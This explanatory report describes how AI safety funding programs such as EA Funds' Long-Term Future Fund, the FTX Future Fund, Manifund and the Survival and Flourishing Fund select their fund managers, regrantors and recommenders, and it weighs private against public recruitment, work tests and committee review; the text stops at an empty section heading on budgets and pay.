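# How AI Safety Regrantors, Fund Managers and Recommenders Are Chosen

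## The three roles and what choosing people for them involves

AI safety is research and policy work aimed at keeping advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, including human extinction. Much of it depends on donations. Many of the donors came to the subject through effective altruism, a movement that took shape around 2010 and whose members use evidence and argument to work out where money and time do the most good. The largest funder with roots in the movement is Coefficient Giving, a foundation called Open Philanthropy until 2025. It mainly gives away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, and employs full-time staff to find and judge grants.

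Five smaller programs have relied largely on part-timers instead: EA Funds, the FTX Future Fund (which lasted less than a year, in 2022), Manifund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and, since the summer of 2026, Lightcone Commons. A part-timer might spend most of the week running a research group or testing AI models, and a few hours helping to decide where other people's money goes. They serve as fund managers, regrantors or recommenders, and the three jobs carry very different powers.

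### One project, three roles

In an invented example, two researchers want $50,000 to spend six months finding out whether chatbots behave better when they can tell a test from real use. They have no organisation supporting them and no record of raising money.

A fund manager sits on a standing committee that decides on applications to a pooled fund. The main example is the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which EA Funds opened in 2017 and is now closing. The two researchers would send in a form. A manager might read it closely, call them and be convinced, but she can't approve a grant alone. She has to persuade her colleagues and then vote with them. Bergal, a manager at the time, listed four permanent members and five guest fund managers, who serve for one or more grant rounds without a regular appointment.

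A regrantor has a budget of someone else's money, which she can grant as she sees fit within broad limits. Manifund, a charity platform that publishes its grants online, gives its regrantors between $50,000 and $400,000 each, according to Richardson's *Reviewing AI safety regranting*. A regrantor could write to the two researchers before they had applied anywhere and offer them the whole $50,000. Manifund's staff would review her recommendation and send the money, according to a copy of the program's page on the Longterm Wiki, but no colleague would have to agree with her. This would be a large grant for the program. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists 146 grants in the cycle that began in April 2025, totaling about $2 million and averaging roughly $14,000, and only ten of them reached $50,000. But in April 2026 Joel Becker, who works at the AI evaluation organisation METR, put $150,000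 into Lyptus Research, a young research group in Sydney, with no other regrantor taking part.

A recommender advises a donor but has no budget or vote. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) organises grant rounds mainly for one donor, Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and invites a new set of recommenders each time. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* calls them "grant evaluators". A recommender who liked the chatbot project would put a value on the first dollars it received and on the later ones, write a note in its favour and perhaps argue with the other recommenders about it. The S-process, a method for turning such valuations into grant sizes, would then combine her figures with everyone else's, and Tallinn would decide how much to rely on her. The researchers might get $50,000, $15,000 or nothing. SFF tells applicants that a round takes six to eight months. The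 two researchers would also first need an established charity to receive the money for them, because SFF does not recommend grants to unsponsored individuals.

Lightcone Commons calls people who do much the same job "evaluators". They rank projects, and several donors, rather than one, choose whose ranking to follow. Evaluators can also stay on from one round to the next.

### Why donors delegate

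The most obvious reason is time. Oliver Habryka, who launched Lightcone Commons, tells donors to set aside about 50 hours per round if they want to pick projects themselves. He estimates that donors who would rather pick evaluators, but don't know any, need about 10 hours to read their work and watch them argue. Donors who bring an adviser they already trust need only two or three hours. Rounds are supposed to happen every three months, so picking projects would take about 200 hours a year. Habryka is promoting his own service, but his estimates seem plausible.

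The roles also require knowledge of the field, because applicants have an incentive to oversell, and few signs of quality are both reliable and hard to fake, as Lightcone Commons warns on its own site. Someone who builds chatbot tests for a living might know within minutes whether the test in the chatbot proposal measures anything, or whether another group has already published the same result. A donor who got rich in trading could still be unsure of both after studying the proposal for a weekend.

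The third reason is that a donor would never hear of some projects. Grantmakers call the supply of fundable projects that reaches them through contacts and applications "deal flow". EA Funds argues that donors without it tend to fund whatever is easiest to find, which disproportionately means the organisations that least need more money. Manifund makes the same point about professional grantmakers, who are each limited by their own network, city and expertise. In its best example, Becker learned in October 2023 that Rob Long, a researcher on AI consciousness, had experiments nearly ready to run but was unsure whether to ask for support. An application process would have missed him because he had not decided to apply. Becker gave him $7,200 to cover five weeks of work. A year later Long founded Eleos AI, which has since raised more than $2 million. Manifund chose this case from its successes,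 however, so it shows that local knowledge can matter but not how often it does.

Coefficient Giving has the money to hire experts outright, but Manifund and the LTFF have each given reasons for using part-timers. Manifund argues that a professional who hands out millions has already funded their best finds, so their last $100,000 goes to something they like much less, while a newcomer can spend a first $100,000 on the one or two things they know better than anybody. It adds that a foundation grows slowly because it must hire, train and manage people, whereas a regranting program can hand out another budget in an afternoon and raise it if the grants turn out well. One LTFF manager explained in *Closing the LTFF* that the fund's managers wanted the judgement of people who spend most of their time on the kind of work it supports, and doubted that full-time grantmaking is a good way to develop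 deep views about a field.

The same announcement contains the best evidence on the other side. Its author conceded that working through many small applications "greatly benefits from focused, dedicated capacity", and that the managers had other work they thought mattered more. EA Funds has applied this lesson to the successor it launched in 2026, the Transformative AI Fund, which has a full-time head and is hiring a full-time grantmaker to work with him. Part-timers seem better at spotting and judging projects than at answering several hundred emails on time.

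Donors who delegate still have to make a judgement, but about people rather than projects. Habryka observes that many wealthy givers hand the job to a relative or an old friend, and he thinks the resulting foundations rarely attract first-rate evaluators. EA Funds acknowledges that a well-informed and well-connected donor may do better without a fund. Other donors have to decide whom to trust or rely on a program to decide for them.

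### Four questions about any method of choosing

A program that accepts applications from anyone may find a good judge its staff have never met. Selecting only by invitation saves a lot of screening, but it limits the program to people the inviters already know. Some programs have combined the two approaches, and some let donors nominate candidates.

The people choosing might look at a work test (a sample task such as evaluating a real application), a record of earlier grantmaking, published writing, or an endorsement from a mutual friend. Each of these measures something a little different. A brilliant researcher can be a poor judge of other people's plans, and a fluent blogger may never have had to turn anyone down. Hardly anyone has a long record of grantmaking until some program has chosen them without one, which pushes the people choosing back towards reputation.

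Sitting committee members, program staff or the donor usually choose who fills these roles. Committee members who select their own colleagues know what the work requires, but they are also likely to prefer people who think as they do. A donor who chooses personally answers to nobody else, but has to spend time that delegation was meant to save.

The last question is how much money and time the person got. SFF allocated $34.33 million in 2025, about $29 million of it to AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025). Twelve recommenders advised on that year's round, or nearly $3 million each. Manifund's 13 regrantors gave away $2 million in the same year, or about $150,000 each. The average recommender had a say over almost twenty times as much money as the average regrantor, but could not have spent any of it without the donor. Time matters as much as money, because a busy person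 can accept a budget or a seat and then do very little with it. New evaluators at Lightcone Commons should expect to work at least 40 to 50 hours at the start and 20 to 30 in every later round, according to the advice for evaluators in *Lightcone Commons*.

### Why a solo grantor needs more careful choosing

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a competent grantmaker acting alone has a 20% chance of funding any given bad project. If five such people vote independently, a majority backs the project only about 6% of the time. Now suppose the program mistakenly appoints someone whose judgement is no better than a coin toss. Acting alone, this person funds the bad project half the time, 30 percentage points more often than the competent grantmaker. As one of the five voters, they raise the committee's error rate from about 6% to about 10%, an increase of less than five points.

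The risk of funding a bad project grows with the number of solo grantors, because an applicant turned down by one can go to the next. If ten competent regrantors decide separately, the chance that at least one approves the bad project is close to 90%. Comparing notes would lower that chance, but the most credulous regrantor would still have an outsized effect on what gets funded.

But the arithmetic can also favour solo grants. If a good project looks odd enough that each person has only a three-in-ten chance of seeing its merit, a committee of five will fund it about one time in six, while at least one of ten people who can each act alone will almost certainly fund it. Anyone who believes that the best early projects look strange to most experts will accept some bad grants in order to catch them, and Manifund defends its program in roughly these terms, as a search for a few large successes.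 A committee also offers less protection than the arithmetic suggests when its members share friends, employers and reading, because they will tend to make the same mistakes.

Programs can compensate for loose selection by keeping budgets small, which caps the damage any one person can do, or by reviewing grants. Lightcone Commons, for example, lets a donor give someone a budget for immediate solo grants and choose whether to check each grant personally, have staff run through a checklist, or let the money go out at once. Donors who use recommenders can also read what each one wrote and then give less weight to any who disappoint them.

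Selection also matters when a committee makes the decisions. When the LTFF's managers stepped down, they closed the fund rather than pass on its name, because they thought its record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people and that a new team should earn its own.

The subject has become pressing again because donors expect a lot of new money from AI company staff. EA Funds cites an estimate by the writer Nan Ransohoff that AI wealth could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to what people intend to give, across all causes. Young (2026) described a sense that the freewheeling regranting of 2022 might be back, and asked in *What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?* which of that year's mistakes to avoid this time.

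### The programs in 2026

The sums are modest for now. The LTFF is closing after making more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million, and the Transformative AI Fund is starting with about $1 million and hopes to raise several times that. Manifund is seeking $2 million to $5 million for its 2026 regrantors. SFF expects to distribute $20 million to $40 million across all its 2026 rounds, which also cover climate change and animal welfare. Its main round has twelve recommenders. Lightcone Commons forecast $15 million to $25 million for its first round, has since decided on the grants, and aims for a similar amount every three months. The Future Fund ended in November 2022, when its funder, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, collapsed.

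## EA Funds: how fund managers are appointed

EA Funds collects donations, mostly from individuals, and grants them through four funds, one each for animal welfare, global health, the effective altruism community and the long-term future. It started in 2017 inside the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a charity that supports the movement. EA Funds says it left CEA in 2020, and it rejoined in 2025. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) began with one manager, and then committees of part-timers ran it for eight years.

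### From one manager to a committee

Nick Beckstead ran the LTFF alone when it opened. He also ran the fund for community projects, and he had a demanding job at Open Philanthropy, where he recommended much larger grants in the same field. When EA Funds presented him to donors, it largely cited his long record of grantmaking in the movement.

Beckstead had a real track record but little time for the fund. In July 2018 a critic on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, pointed out that the LTFF held more than $1 million and had reported only one grant, of about $14,000. Beckstead replied that he had just recommended grants that would use up the balance. He explained that he could make most of the grants he wanted through Open Philanthropy, and that he put that work first because more money was at stake. He rarely gave much thought to unsolicited proposals from small new projects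 because he couldn't vet them properly. He agreed that a manager with more time would probably be better, if CEA could find someone qualified.

That autumn the Centre for Effective Altruism put a committee of five in charge and kept Beckstead as an adviser. It expected a team to put in more hours, explain its grants more fully and give more people practice at grantmaking. It also hoped to widen the "total coverage of the personal networks of the grant makers", since each manager would hear of different projects. Elie Hassenfeld kept sole charge of the global health fund, partly for comparison with the team approach.

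Matt Fallshaw, a businessman and longtime adviser to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (an AI safety research group), chaired the new LTFF committee. When readers asked how he had picked the other four members, he said he had consulted Marek Duda, who was responsible for EA Funds at CEA. He had chosen them partly for "their intelligence, knowledge and connections", meaning connections to expert advisers and likely grantees. He did not mention an application form or test.

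One reader saw no research expert on the list and asked what qualified these people to judge research. Fallshaw said he had followed the field for ten years and promised to consult outsiders whenever the committee knew too little. The reader objected that nobody would let a panel of vaccine enthusiasts choose vaccine research, because they couldn't tell whether the methods were sound or whether another laboratory was already doing the work. Fallshaw's arrangement could still work if the managers recognized when they knew too little and knew someone better to ask, but choosing managers for their connections helps only with the second.

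Lewis Bollard, who chaired the Animal Welfare Fund, tried another method at the same time. He picked one colleague himself and let Animal Charity Evaluators, a charity that rates animal groups, fill two seats with staff of its choosing. He wanted to counter his own bias towards people who shared his views. After critics attacked the charity's research, Bollard concluded that he should have chosen the two individuals himself, because donors might think the fund represented the charity's views. He still thought both were good at the job.

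The committees' membership soon began to change. In *Changes to EA Funds management teams (June 2019)*, SamDeere (2019) announced that Fallshaw was leaving the LTFF and that Matt Wage, already a member, would become chair. Oliver Habryka, another member, said that Fallshaw had cited lack of time. The fund chairs and CEA agreed on that summer's appointments after consulting other managers and outside advisers. The announcement included biographies of the new appointees but gave no criteria for choosing them.

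*EA Funds has appointed new fund managers* (Jonas_ and SamDeere, 2021) later called these practices "somewhat ad hoc". (Jonas_ is the forum name of Jonas Vollmer, then the executive director of EA Funds.) Managers had also never had fixed terms, so EA Funds had no regular occasion to reconsider whether a manager should stay.

### The private round of December 2020 to February 2021

By late 2020 the managers, all volunteers, could not keep up. The November grant round had brought a record number of applications, and several managers expected to leave soon for other projects. EA Funds wanted more capacity and a clearer procedure. It also wanted managers who, unlike program officers at big foundations, did not already control a large budget elsewhere, which Beckstead's time in charge had suggested might matter.

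EA Funds ran the search privately. In December it asked sitting managers, trustees and other advisers to nominate candidates, and sent those candidates the job description and application form. They could also suggest others from their own networks. Sitting managers could apply for another term. Sixty-six new candidates applied across the LTFF, the Animal Welfare Fund and the EA Infrastructure Fund, which supports the effective altruism movement. EA Funds did not publish a figure for each fund.

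Candidates then took work tests, in which they evaluated a grant and wrote up ideas for "active grantmaking", which means getting new projects started rather than waiting for applications. Candidates for chair also wrote a strategy for the fund. Candidates could submit relevant existing work instead, such as work from an earlier application to Open Philanthropy. Two or more reviewers usually graded the work without knowing who had written it. EA Funds used interviews, internal discussion, and formal and informal references to resolve remaining doubts.

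Four people made the final decisions: Vollmer, Claire Zabel, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Beckstead, who had once run the LTFF by himself. Vollmer was on the committee as executive director, and the other three were CEA trustees. Members stepped out of some discussions because of conflicts of interest. A reader asked for the recusal policy, and Vollmer posted a draft ten months later, in January 2022. It covered romantic relationships, close friendships, close working relationships and shared homes, but its rules and examples were about grants. It included no guidance for a member whose friend applied to become a fund manager.

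Work tests alone did not decide appointments. Some candidates evaluated grants very well but were below average at thinking up new ones, or the reverse, and the committee gave slightly more weight to evaluation. More experienced candidates typically had less time. The committee also struggled to decide how much a good reference should make up for a poor test, since a poor result might only mean that the candidate had an off day or had never done that kind of task. Jonas_ and SamDeere reported that the committee took a middle route and was unsure whether that was right.

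After the search, the LTFF committee consisted of Asya Bergal as chair, Habryka and Adam Gleave. Habryka had been a member since 2018 and Bergal since June 2020, so the search brought in at most one new permanent manager. Bergal had just accepted a job at Open Philanthropy. EA Funds had said it preferred people who did not also direct money elsewhere, but it decided that in her case the benefits outweighed the drawbacks.

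The appointments ran for two years, with the March and April 2021 grant round as a trial. Managers could now choose to work as contractors for $40 an hour instead of volunteering. The pay was probably too low to change anyone's mind about the job, since most of the people EA Funds wanted were short of time rather than money.

### The argument over recruiting in private

EA Funds defended the private search partly on grounds of trust. Managers control large sums and see sensitive information about applicants, and EA Funds thought strangers would be considerably harder to vet than people its staff or advisers already knew. It also believed that managers with large networks in the relevant fields do much better at the job, and it expected to hear of the best-connected candidates through its own contacts. A public search would also have taken more of everyone's time.

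Jonas_ and SamDeere offered some evidence for the argument about networks. They reported that applicants recommended directly to EA Funds did "substantially better" on the anonymised work tests, on average, than those recommended by other candidates or community members. Since the graders didn't know whose work they were reading, this suggests that the organisers' contacts weren't just recommending their friends.

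But EA Funds didn't publish the scores or the size of each group, so outsiders can't tell whether the gap was large and reliable or came from a handful of applicants. Everyone in the comparison had also been recommended by someone. People recommended directly did better than those recommended second-hand, but we don't know how either group would have compared with the people in dispute, those who answered a public advertisement.

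The tests may also have rewarded familiarity with the movement's grantmakers. Someone who has spent years around them knows how they lay out an evaluation, which considerations they expect to see and which organisations have already tried an idea. Some of that knowledge is useful on the job, and a good test should measure it, but the rest is convention that a capable outsider could learn in a month. Submitted work could add to the advantage, because someone who had reached the test stage at Open Philanthropy already had a suitable sample. EA Funds has never reported whether people with high scores made better grants.

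A private search can miss strong candidates even if recommended candidates score much higher on average than strangers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 recommended candidates average 60 points on a test and 200 strangers average 50. Both groups' scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, and the fund wants people who score above 75. It can expect to find between two and three of them among the recommended candidates and about one among the strangers. A private search would then find roughly two-thirds of the strong candidates with one-sixth of the reading. A fund with three seats to fill might reasonably accept that, but it would keep missing the same sort of people each time it recruited.

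Brian Tan, a member of the effective altruism movement, wrote in the comments that he wanted to be considered. He accepted the private search for permanent managers but asked for a public form for guest managers, who serve for shorter periods. He estimated a 5 to 10% chance that he would match the people EA Funds would hire privately, and guessed that about ten others were in his position. He knew of nobody in EA Funds' network who would nominate him.

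Vollmer answered that if 200 people each spent an hour on a form, EA Funds might appoint five of them, who might each work about 50 hours in all. The movement would then spend 200 hours choosing who did 250 hours of work. Tan suggested a ten-minute form instead, followed by a one-hour application for the best 10 to 30 people. For Vollmer's 200 applicants, that would take at most about 63 hours in total, though EA Funds would still have to read everything. Vollmer agreed that a form might be worthwhile once EA Funds had a faster and more reliable way to screen applications.

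His calculation seems too pessimistic, because it includes only the hours a guest manager would work. EA Funds also wanted to use guest positions to find permanent managers, and finding even one good one could affect grants for years. Vollmer assured Tan that the existing process would reach anyone as well connected as Tan, and said he already knew some of Tan's work. That may have settled Tan's case, but it didn't help people with fewer connections.

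EA Funds warned in its announcement that relying too heavily on informal references "could lead to echo-chamber effects". Recruitment for the Infrastructure Fund may already have shown this effect. EA Funds wanted that committee to balance longtermists, who give priority to the far future, with people focused on present-day problems such as poverty. It received far more strong applications from longtermists, and a reader complained that everyone connected with the fund seemed to be a longtermist. The nominators' social circles could explain the imbalance, though a public advertisement might have drawn a similar mix if longtermists were more interested in the work. EA Funds approached more candidates focused on present-day problems but still planned to appoint mostly on performance.

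How much a manager's network matters depends on how the fund finds its projects. The LTFF took applications from anyone, so good proposals could reach it even if no manager had met the applicants. But in 2021 EA Funds also wanted managers to start projects, and having many contacts helps with that. The case for recruiting managers through networks is therefore fairly strong for starting projects and weaker for judging applications.

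### Guest fund managers as a trial

EA Funds introduced guest fund managers in the same announcement and planned to choose them by much the same process as permanent ones. Daniel Eth, Ozzie Gooen and Evan Hubinger joined the LTFF as guest managers in March and April 2021.

A guest seat let EA Funds try out someone promising but inexperienced without making a permanent appointment. A full grant round shows things that a work test on one finished proposal may not, such as whether the person answers emails, changes their mind when a colleague finds a flaw, and can turn down a likeable applicant. EA Funds also hoped to build a pool of people it could appoint when it needed more permanent managers, bring in different views, and train grantmakers for other organisations.

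The scheme led to a permanent seat at least once, for Hubinger. Bergal believes that another guest, Gooen, was the first to suggest replacing the LTFF's three fixed rounds a year with applications at any time, which she considered the biggest change she pushed for as chair. Two good outcomes among the first three guests is encouraging, but EA Funds has never published how many guests it tried or how many it kept.

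Guest managers at first added to the workload of the overworked committee they were meant to relieve. The chair and staff had to assess and train them, and permanent managers had to check their recommendations with extra care because they were less experienced. Donors also had less chance to see in advance who would be spending their money. EA Funds had planned to name guests only in its reports on each round, about two months later. When a reader asked why their identities were secret, Vollmer said that they were not, but that keeping a list up to date was a hassle, and added the names that day.

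### Hiring after 2021

The committee's membership soon changed. Gleave, Hubinger and Rebecca Kagan left; Hubinger and Kagan had joined as permanent managers during Bergal's time on the fund. Linchuan Zhang joined and stayed. Bergal said most of the managers who left did so because they wanted to put their other work first. The two-year terms had given EA Funds a set date to reconsider managers, but many decided for themselves when to leave.

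The LTFF's workload grew from 211 applications in 2020 to 878 between March 2022 and March 2023, and its grants rose from about $1.3 million a year to about $9.1 million. Managers generally worked on the fund three to ten hours a week. By 2023, most applications went to only one manager before Bergal, the chair, gave a second opinion. She felt that the fund had gone from a "lively epistemic forum" to a "solitary grantmaking machine".

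So the committee became less of a safeguard against a poor appointment, because each grant increasingly depended on one manager's assessment and a check by a busy chair. New appointments also added to Bergal's work, since applications whose main evaluator had just joined took the most time.

Bergal found it hard to recruit fund managers, especially in technical AI alignment, the research on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Strong researchers mostly preferred to do research. She wasn't convinced that people already doing good work should also manage a fund, though other managers disagreed. She admitted that her doubts had made her a poor recruiter.

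Kagan, who had served on the fund, went further and argued that it should hire people with more time and less expertise, because its managers had a fair amount of power but very little time, training or support. She thought it had recruited from too narrow a pool and that plenty of other people could do the job well. She had left when the collapse of FTX added to her duties on the board of the charity that housed EA Funds. She did not return because she had grown sceptical of money moving mainly within existing social circles with little supervision. Kagan acknowledged that she had not done the hiring and might be wrong about the supply of candidates.

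Her view and Bergal's are more compatible than they first appear. If the best researchers won't give the fund enough time, it may do better to appoint someone less expert who will, particularly for small grants, where a late decision can do as much damage as a wrong one. Between January 2022 and April 2023, the LTFF's median response time was 29 days, and some applicants waited far longer. By the time Bergal announced she was stepping down, the fund was also inviting readers to express interest in becoming managers, much as Tan had proposed.

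### The public search for a chair in 2023

In October 2023 the LTFF advertised for its first full-time chair. *The Long-Term Future Fund is looking for a full-time fund chair* (Linch, calebp and abergal, 2023) sets out the reasons for the hire, the criteria and the stages of the hiring process. Zhang, Caleb Parikh (then EA Funds' only full-time employee) and Bergal, posting under those forum names, wrote that having part-time managers had many advantages but made it difficult to move quickly or plan ahead.

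They wanted someone who had led a significant project and understood technical alignment, or another relevant young science, fairly deeply. Three years of direct research would be one sign of that understanding. They also asked for honesty, reliability, comfort with fundraising, skill at rough numerical estimates and a reputation for good judgement among people the candidate respected. Substantial grantmaking experience and a strong network were only bonuses. In 2021 EA Funds had cited the value of networks as a reason to keep its search private.

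The warning signs included having only run projects that a boss or adviser started, dreading meetings, strongly disliking disappointing others, and scoring below the 30th percentile for conscientiousness on a standard personality test. A commenter objected that he had scored in the third percentile while working as a grantmaker, probably because he compared himself with unusually diligent people. Zhang replied that he also had a problem with low conscientiousness, and that he thought it would make someone a worse chair. The commenter had a point about the test, though, and a fund that wants reliable people would do better to ask candidates' former colleagues.

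Anyone could apply through a form that took up to an hour and included screening questions. The fund planned to interview about 30 candidates and give them paid trial tasks. It might then offer one of them a three-month trial as chair, and would make the post permanent if the trial went at least as well as expected. The salary was $120,000 to $240,000. Zhang estimated that a good chair could add between $500,000 and $5 million of value a year, so even the lower figure would justify a fairly expensive search.

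The fund strongly preferred someone living in the San Francisco Bay Area, though it would seriously consider remote candidates. One reader worried that this would reinforce the concentration of funding there, just as EA Funds was trying to become more independent of Open Philanthropy. Parikh answered that EA Funds' other full-time staff and many fund managers worked in Berkeley, and that they found working in person very useful. He also expected more of the fund's grantees to be there than in any other area of similar size, and said the team might move to be near a chair who could not relocate.

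These are good reasons for a small team to share an office, but they don't fully address the worry. A chair who lives among grantees and other funders will hear about local projects sooner and can check local people more easily. Parikh's regular trips to Britain and Boston would help a little, as he said. A public advertisement with a strong preference for one region lets people outside the network apply, but it still favours those who already live near it or can afford to move there.

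The fund extended its deadline to 17 November and finished assessing the first batch of applications within days, but it was still hiring. It doesn't seem to have announced an appointment. In December 2025 Ryan Carey, a reader, asked under the advertisement whether the fund had decided against having a chair. Parikh was leading the LTFF when it closed the following summer. Perhaps nobody was good enough, the best candidate turned the job down, or the fund's plans changed. Because the reason is unknown, the episode isn't good evidence that public recruitment works badly.

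### The 2026 search for a full-time head

After EA Funds rejoined the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) in mid-2025, CEA decided that each fund needed a full-time leader. It first looked for a director to oversee all the funds, and invited public applications in *CEA is hiring for a Director of EA Funds*. Loïc Watine, previously a senior manager at a poverty research charity, became director in January 2026. Three months later, he wrote in *A brief update on EA Funds, and a recruitment announcement* (2026) that part-time managers remained very helpful but that strategy, fundraising and prompt decisions "all require full-time attention".

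His main evidence was the Animal Welfare Fund, whose annual fundraising grew from about $3 million to about $10 million in little more than a year under full-time leadership. EA Funds credits Karolina Sarek, who took on the full-time role and hired a team. She had been a part-time manager since the 2019 reshuffle, so the fund already had the right person and gained mostly from having more of her time. The case is a limited guide for AI safety because it covers a single fund and the figures measure how much money it raised, not how well it spent it.

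The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) was already looking for a counterpart at the LTFF. In an advertisement also posted on the job site DailyRemote, it sought a head for a new version of the fund, who would help redefine its strategy and, by default, give it a new name. Candidates needed to know the main research directions, organisations and people in AI safety or in work on AI's other consequences. They also needed an entrepreneurial outlook, strong interpersonal skills and a commitment to the principles of effective altruism, but not deep familiarity with its community. CEA valued existing networks and grantmaking experience but did not require them, and would accept comparable experience from investment, policy advice or research leadership.

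These requirements were broader than those of 2023, when the fund wanted a fairly deep technical understanding. They suited a job that now included building a team and finding new donors. The job was remote, with a preference for time zones between the US Pacific coast and central Europe. CEA offered a package worth $157,435 in the United States or £94,711 in Britain, and more for an exceptional candidate, whom it might appoint as a director.

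CEA planned seven steps: an application, a test task, a short interview, a second test task, three or four final interviews, a work trial of one or two days, and reference checks. Candidates had entered the private round through recommendations, but in this round someone without one could do well on both test tasks before CEA contacted any references. The work trial was much shorter than the three months planned in 2023, which made it easier for candidates with jobs, but it could hardly show whether someone would still be answering applicants promptly in their fourth month.

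Lowe Lundin got the job, and EA Funds introduced him as head of the Transformative AI Fund in August 2026. He previously ran the AI grantmaking program at Astralis Foundation and led Meta Charity Funders, and before that he worked on AI in venture capital and finance. His forum profile gave his title as Head of the Long-Term Future Fund at CEA, which matches the advertised post, so he very probably came through the public search. CEA has not said how many people applied, who made the decision, how he did on the tasks or whether it followed all seven steps.

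In that respect donors know less about this appointment than about the private one five years earlier, for which EA Funds published the number of new applicants, the names of the people who decided and its own doubts about the outcome. Lundin's background fits what CEA asked for, but it differs from that of the people the LTFF usually chose, who spent most of their week on the kind of work they were funding. Parikh will advise the new fund, which should preserve some of the old committee's knowledge. Giving What We Can, a charity that advises donors, notes on its *Effective Altruism Funds* page that the fund has a different team and that the charity has not yet evaluated it.

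EA Funds also advertised publicly for Lundin's first grantmaking colleague. The EA movement's *Opportunities Board* listed a full-time post for an associate program officer, with applications due by 3 September 2026. More than 80% of the work would be grantmaking. EA Funds said it cared most that candidates showed initiative and knew the field well enough to have their own views.

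## The FTX Future Fund in 2022: invitations, an open form and partial randomisation

Nick Beckstead had lacked the time to vet small new projects when he ran the LTFF alone, and in 2022 he faced the same problem on a much larger scale. At the end of February he launched the FTX Future Fund as its chief executive, with three colleagues: Leopold Aschenbrenner, Ketan Ramakrishnan and the philosopher Will MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism. They planned to give away at least $100 million that year, and up to $1 billion if they found enough good projects. Most of the money came from Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The fund's interests included AI, pandemics and economic growth, but it had no specialist staff for any of its areas.

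The Future Fund chose more than 150 people in about six weeks, whereas EA Funds had taken about three months to choose a handful of managers. The Future Fund gave most of these people a budget and the rest a fast way to suggest grants, and it wanted to know within six months whether the idea worked. One stated aim was to find people who could become strong grantmakers, so the program was partly a way to select them by seeing who used the money well.

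### Three ways in

The fund had already invited a first group of regrantors when it opened. In *The Future Fund's Regranting Program*, leopold (Aschenbrenner's forum name) and Beckstead (2022) put the group at 21 people, though the fund later gave the figure as 20. They did not explain how the fund had picked these regrantors. The fund planned to invite more about a month later, partly from its own networks and partly through a process open to anyone.

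To be considered as a regrantor, someone the fund didn't know had to fill in a short form to register interest and another to recommend at least one grant. Anyone could nominate someone else. Staff read the submissions as they came in and hoped to send new invitations by the end of March. leopold and Beckstead mentioned no interviews, references or graded tests.

Asking for a grant idea was a quick substitute for a work test, taking the candidate perhaps an hour or two. It gave the fund a lead it could follow up even if it turned the candidate down. It also tested what the fund most wanted, knowledge of projects its own staff would miss. But the fund could learn little from one good idea about how a person would handle a weak proposal from a friend, or choose among ten plausible ones.

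By June the fund had withdrawn its public form for recommending grants and an "expression of interest" form because both had produced less useful information than it hoped, according to *Future Fund June 2022 Update* (Beckstead, leopold and colleagues, 2022). The "expression of interest" form may have been the one for would-be regrantors or one for people who wanted a job at the fund. The update does not include how many people applied to be regrantors, or what share of the final group came in through the regrantor form rather than by invitation or referral.

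The fund's open call for projects hints at who answers public forms. It ran for three weeks, with heavy promotion on Twitter, and drew more than 1,700 applications. The staff had hoped for technology founders from outside their circles, but most of the applications that interested them came from people already working on the same problems or already in the effective altruism movement.

A reader, Locke_USA, objected that three weeks was too short for an outsider with a full-time job to develop a fundable plan. Another, Minh Nguyen, followed Bankman-Fried on Twitter and had ties to the movement, but learned of the fund only in mid-April, after the deadline. Both had a point, which also applies to the regrantor form. The fund announced that form on the movement's own forum and gave people about a month to respond, so it probably reached few people outside the movement.

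### The people the fund wanted

leopold and Beckstead were looking for "people who have great grant ideas that we're likely to miss". They wanted expertise in one of the fund's areas, good judgement about people and projects, varied contacts, and enough drive to get new things started rather than wait for applications. Regrantors also had to treat applicants well and think about how their money might affect the field around them.

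The Future Fund's team leaned towards people who did not already have easy access to funds and those who would learn a lot from the job. They promised that the list would not be just a "who's who" of effective altruism and expected that many of the people they most admired would get no budget. The fund was also less likely to approve grants to organisations that the movement's donors already supported.

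This standard differed from that of EA Funds, which had wanted the best available judge for each seat. The Future Fund had little use for an excellent judge who knew the same people as Beckstead, because Beckstead could find those projects himself, and it might gain more from a less experienced person at a university he had never visited.

The criteria were in tension with the fund's recruitment methods, because people who come by invitation or referral are the most likely to share the organisers' contacts. The fund may have corrected for this by favouring applicants from the open form whom it did not know. It kept the list secret, so outsiders could not check whether it had fulfilled its promise.

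An exchange under the announcement shows how much the fund still relied on personal ties. A donor who was already making his own AI safety grants asked whether regrantors could fund people they knew, since several of his most promising grants had come through friends. Aschenbrenner replied that they could, but they had to disclose any conflict of interest, and the fund might then refuse the grant. He thought knowing many people was part of what made someone a good regrantor.

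### Expansion and the lottery

In early April the fund went from about 20 regrantors to more than 100. It also added grant recommenders, who had no budget but could propose grants through a streamlined form. The staff gave their proposals some deference. Beckstead and colleagues put the number of recommenders at more than 50 in one part of the update and more than 60 in another.

The four staff cannot have spent long on each person. The open call had closed on 21 March, and they had told its 1,700 applicants to expect most decisions within 14 days, so they were reading project applications in the same few weeks as they were choosing well over a hundred advisers.

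Beckstead and colleagues explained that they wanted to try several versions of the program and had "in part randomized participation" in them. They added that randomising had helped to prevent quarrels over who got in and how much money each person received. They did not describe the pool or the odds, or say whether the randomisation covered the first 20 people or the size of anyone's budget. They may have randomised only who got a budget and who got the form, or also who got in at all.

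A lottery of this kind is a good way to test whether giving people budgets leads them to find more good projects. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the staff found 160 acceptable candidates, drew 100 names to receive budgets and gave the other 60 the form. Chance alone would decide who got a budget, so if the people with budgets found more good projects, the budgets would very likely be the reason. The fund could then decide whether budgets were worth the extra risk.

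The staff could not learn from the draw whether they had picked the right 160 people, because everyone in it had passed the same screening. To test the screening, they would have had to admit a few of the people they meant to reject. A less drastic test would be to rate each candidate before the draw and check later whether the highly rated ones made better grants. This takes almost no effort, and any program that picks grantmakers could do it.

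A lottery can limit resentment by letting disappointed candidates blame bad luck instead of the staff's opinion of them. The fund reported less drama than it had expected. But it had also given regrantors careful guidance on what to say about the program, and it did not publish their names. People who didn't know that a colleague had a million dollars to give away had little reason for resentment, so the secrecy may have prevented more of it than the lottery did.

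### Budgets and pay

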